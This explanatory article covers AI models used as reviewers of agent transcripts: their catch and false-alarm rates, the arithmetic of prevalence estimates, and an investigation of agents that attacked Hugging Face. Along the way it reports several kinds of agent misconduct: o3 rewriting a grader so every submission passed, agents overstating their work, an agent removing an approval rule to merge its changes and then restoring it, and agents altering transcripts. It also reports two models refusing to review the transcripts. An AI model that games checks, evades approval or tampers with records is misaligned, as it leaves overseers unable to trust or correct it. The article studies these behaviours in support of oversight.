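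METR hadn't tried hard to improve its instructions to the reviewers, and it expected better instructions and newer models to reduce such failures.

### The same test a year later

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran METR's tests with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with two of the original reviewers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

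All the reviewers caught the case in which OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system for solving programming contest problems, changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. The model had found that it shared a software library with the program that graded its work. The reviewers missed some trickier cases.

Better models may not explain the whole improvement on reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of cases. GPT-5 was also the best reviewer in METR's test, where the highest catch rate was 87%. METR released only 7,179 of its transcripts, so the two studies may have tested GPT-5 on different cases. The full collection has about 100 examples of reward hacking, so a few cases can also change the result by several percentage points.

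Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have reviewed them under different instructions, but kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Anyone who uses AI reviewers has to record refusals separately, because a transcript that a model refused to review could otherwise be mistaken for one in which it found nothing.

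Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, which contains only risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which would make 40% of the flags real. That ratio depends on how common misconduct is as well as how good the reviewer is.

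### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts and 100 of them contain misconduct. A reviewer that catches 80% of the misconduct and has a 5% false-positive rate flags 80 of those 100 transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged transcripts, about 14%, contain misconduct.

The table shows how this changes with the amount of misconduct and the false-positive rate. The reviewer catches 80% in every row.

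| Bad transcripts in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 50 | 62% | 20 |

An AI reviewer saves a lot of work even when most of its flags are false. At half an hour per transcript, a person could check the 575 flagged transcripts in about seven weeks, while reading all 10,000 would take nearly two and a half years.

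By Kaur's method, the absence of a flag divides the odds of misconduct in a particular transcript by 4.75, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.2%. But the 9,425 transcripts that the reviewer didn't flag still include the 20 missed cases, and someone who read 300 of those transcripts at random would have slightly less than a 50% chance of finding even one.

Adding a second reviewer reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated. If people read only the transcripts that both reviewers flag, they see about 25 false alarms, but only 64 of the 100 bad transcripts. If they read everything that either reviewer flags, they see 96 of the bad transcripts, but also 965 false alarms. A second reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as a critic and the model it judges sometimes do.

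A much lower false-positive rate would help more, as the last row of the table shows, but it is hard to verify. Even if a reviewer raised no false alarms on the 1,014 harmless MALT transcripts that people checked, the 3/n rule would only put its false-positive rate below about 0.3%. The rate could still be higher on a company's own transcripts, because they may be quite different from transcripts of METR's tasks.

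### Counting cases without finding them all

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Researchers can adjust an estimate for the reviewers' errors without knowing which transcripts the reviewers misjudged.

If q is the share of transcripts that the reviewer flags, t is the share of bad transcripts it catches and f is its false-positive rate, the share of transcripts that are bad is

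p = (q − f) / (t − f).

In the example, q is 5.75%, t is 80% and f is 5%, so p is 0.75/75, or 1%, which is correct.

When misconduct is this rare, however, the formula is very sensitive to f. A test on 1,014 harmless transcripts can measure a false-positive rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 percentage points either way. If the true rate were 3.7%, the same 575 flags would mean 2.7% of the transcripts were bad. If it were 6.3%, the formula would give a negative number.

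Checking a random sample of the flags gives a better estimate and doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate. If people read 100 of the 575 flags and find that 14 are real, the total number of real flags is probably about 80. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives 100 bad transcripts, with a 95% range of about 60 to 160, which is precise enough for many purposes. But the catch rate still has to be right. If agents start to misbehave in a way that the reviewer never notices, neither method will count those cases.

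A company can accept 20 missed cases if it wants to know whether a new model cheats more often than the last one, but not if any one of them might be an agent deleting the only backup. Missed cases matter less to the comparison if the same reviewer checks both models and misses about the same share of each model's cheating.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI reviewers to estimate how often two behaviours occurred in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The first was overstating how complete or well tested the work was, and the second was weakening a check on the work without the user's permission. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe cases of the first and 1.9% contained severe cases of the second. In one session, an agent removed a rule requiring another person to approve its changes, merged them, and restored the rule.

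With rates this low, false alarms could easily distort the results. If the reviewer wrongly labelled 1% of harmless sessions as severe, that alone would account for about half of each figure. The researchers therefore spent much of their effort on reducing false positives:

1. They wrote detailed rules for each behaviour, with help from a Claude Fable model, including examples of what does and doesn't count.
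2. They tried the rules on 100 random sessions, read cases the reviewer had called severe, and compared some of its verdicts with labels they had written themselves.
3. They had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case that each severe verdict was wrong, then decide whether to overturn it. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the rules.

Claude Opus 5 was the final reviewer, so the refusals in Hall and Thompson's study probably had more to do with the instructions than with reading transcripts in general.

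The rules specify behaviour that is hard to define. They also require the reviewer to quote the agent's words and the evidence against them, and to say where both appear. A person can then look up the passages and judge many flags without reading the whole session. The reviewer has to treat uncertain cases as not severe, which reduces false alarms but may make the estimates too low.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

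In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators worked.

The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Hall and Thompson, the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so the investigators could check only a small part of the material themselves. They left much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents" and used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, which pay for automated access to a model. That is about $300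 per transcript, although some of the credits paid for other work. OpenAI had to raise their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

The investigators warned that their AI analysts may have made mistakes that nobody caught, and that the analysts' biases probably influenced the investigators' own impressions. One of the analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under investigation, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Help Net Security reports that people also tend to accept an agent's stated intention when they review its code together with its explanation, which makes their review less independent.

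The investigators found some mistakes only because they returned to OpenAI. A word that occurred throughout the messages seemed to be the name of a project stage, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. A classifier that sorted the messages confused two categories so often that the investigators merged the two.

METR and Redwood also depended on OpenAI for the records. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts, but even this didn't contain all the relevant activity. The agents had also slightly altered about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. An AI reviewer could therefore be wrong about what happened even if it read the transcripts correctly.

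The investigators acknowledged that their methods would not have protected them from deceptive AI analysts. Hall and Thompson have begun to study a related problem, whether a model reviews other models from the same company fairly. Rhodes and Singer found little favouritism when a Claude model judged short answers, but a reviewer of a long transcript has many more chances to leave something out.

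Requiring AI reviewers to quote the transcripts makes false accusations easier to detect, because a person can look up the passage. It doesn't help when a reviewer leaves out misconduct and reports that it found nothing. Using AI reviewers from several companies could reveal some of these omissions. Investigators could also mix in transcripts with known misconduct and see whether the reviewers report it, though a deceptive model might recognise the test cases and report only those.
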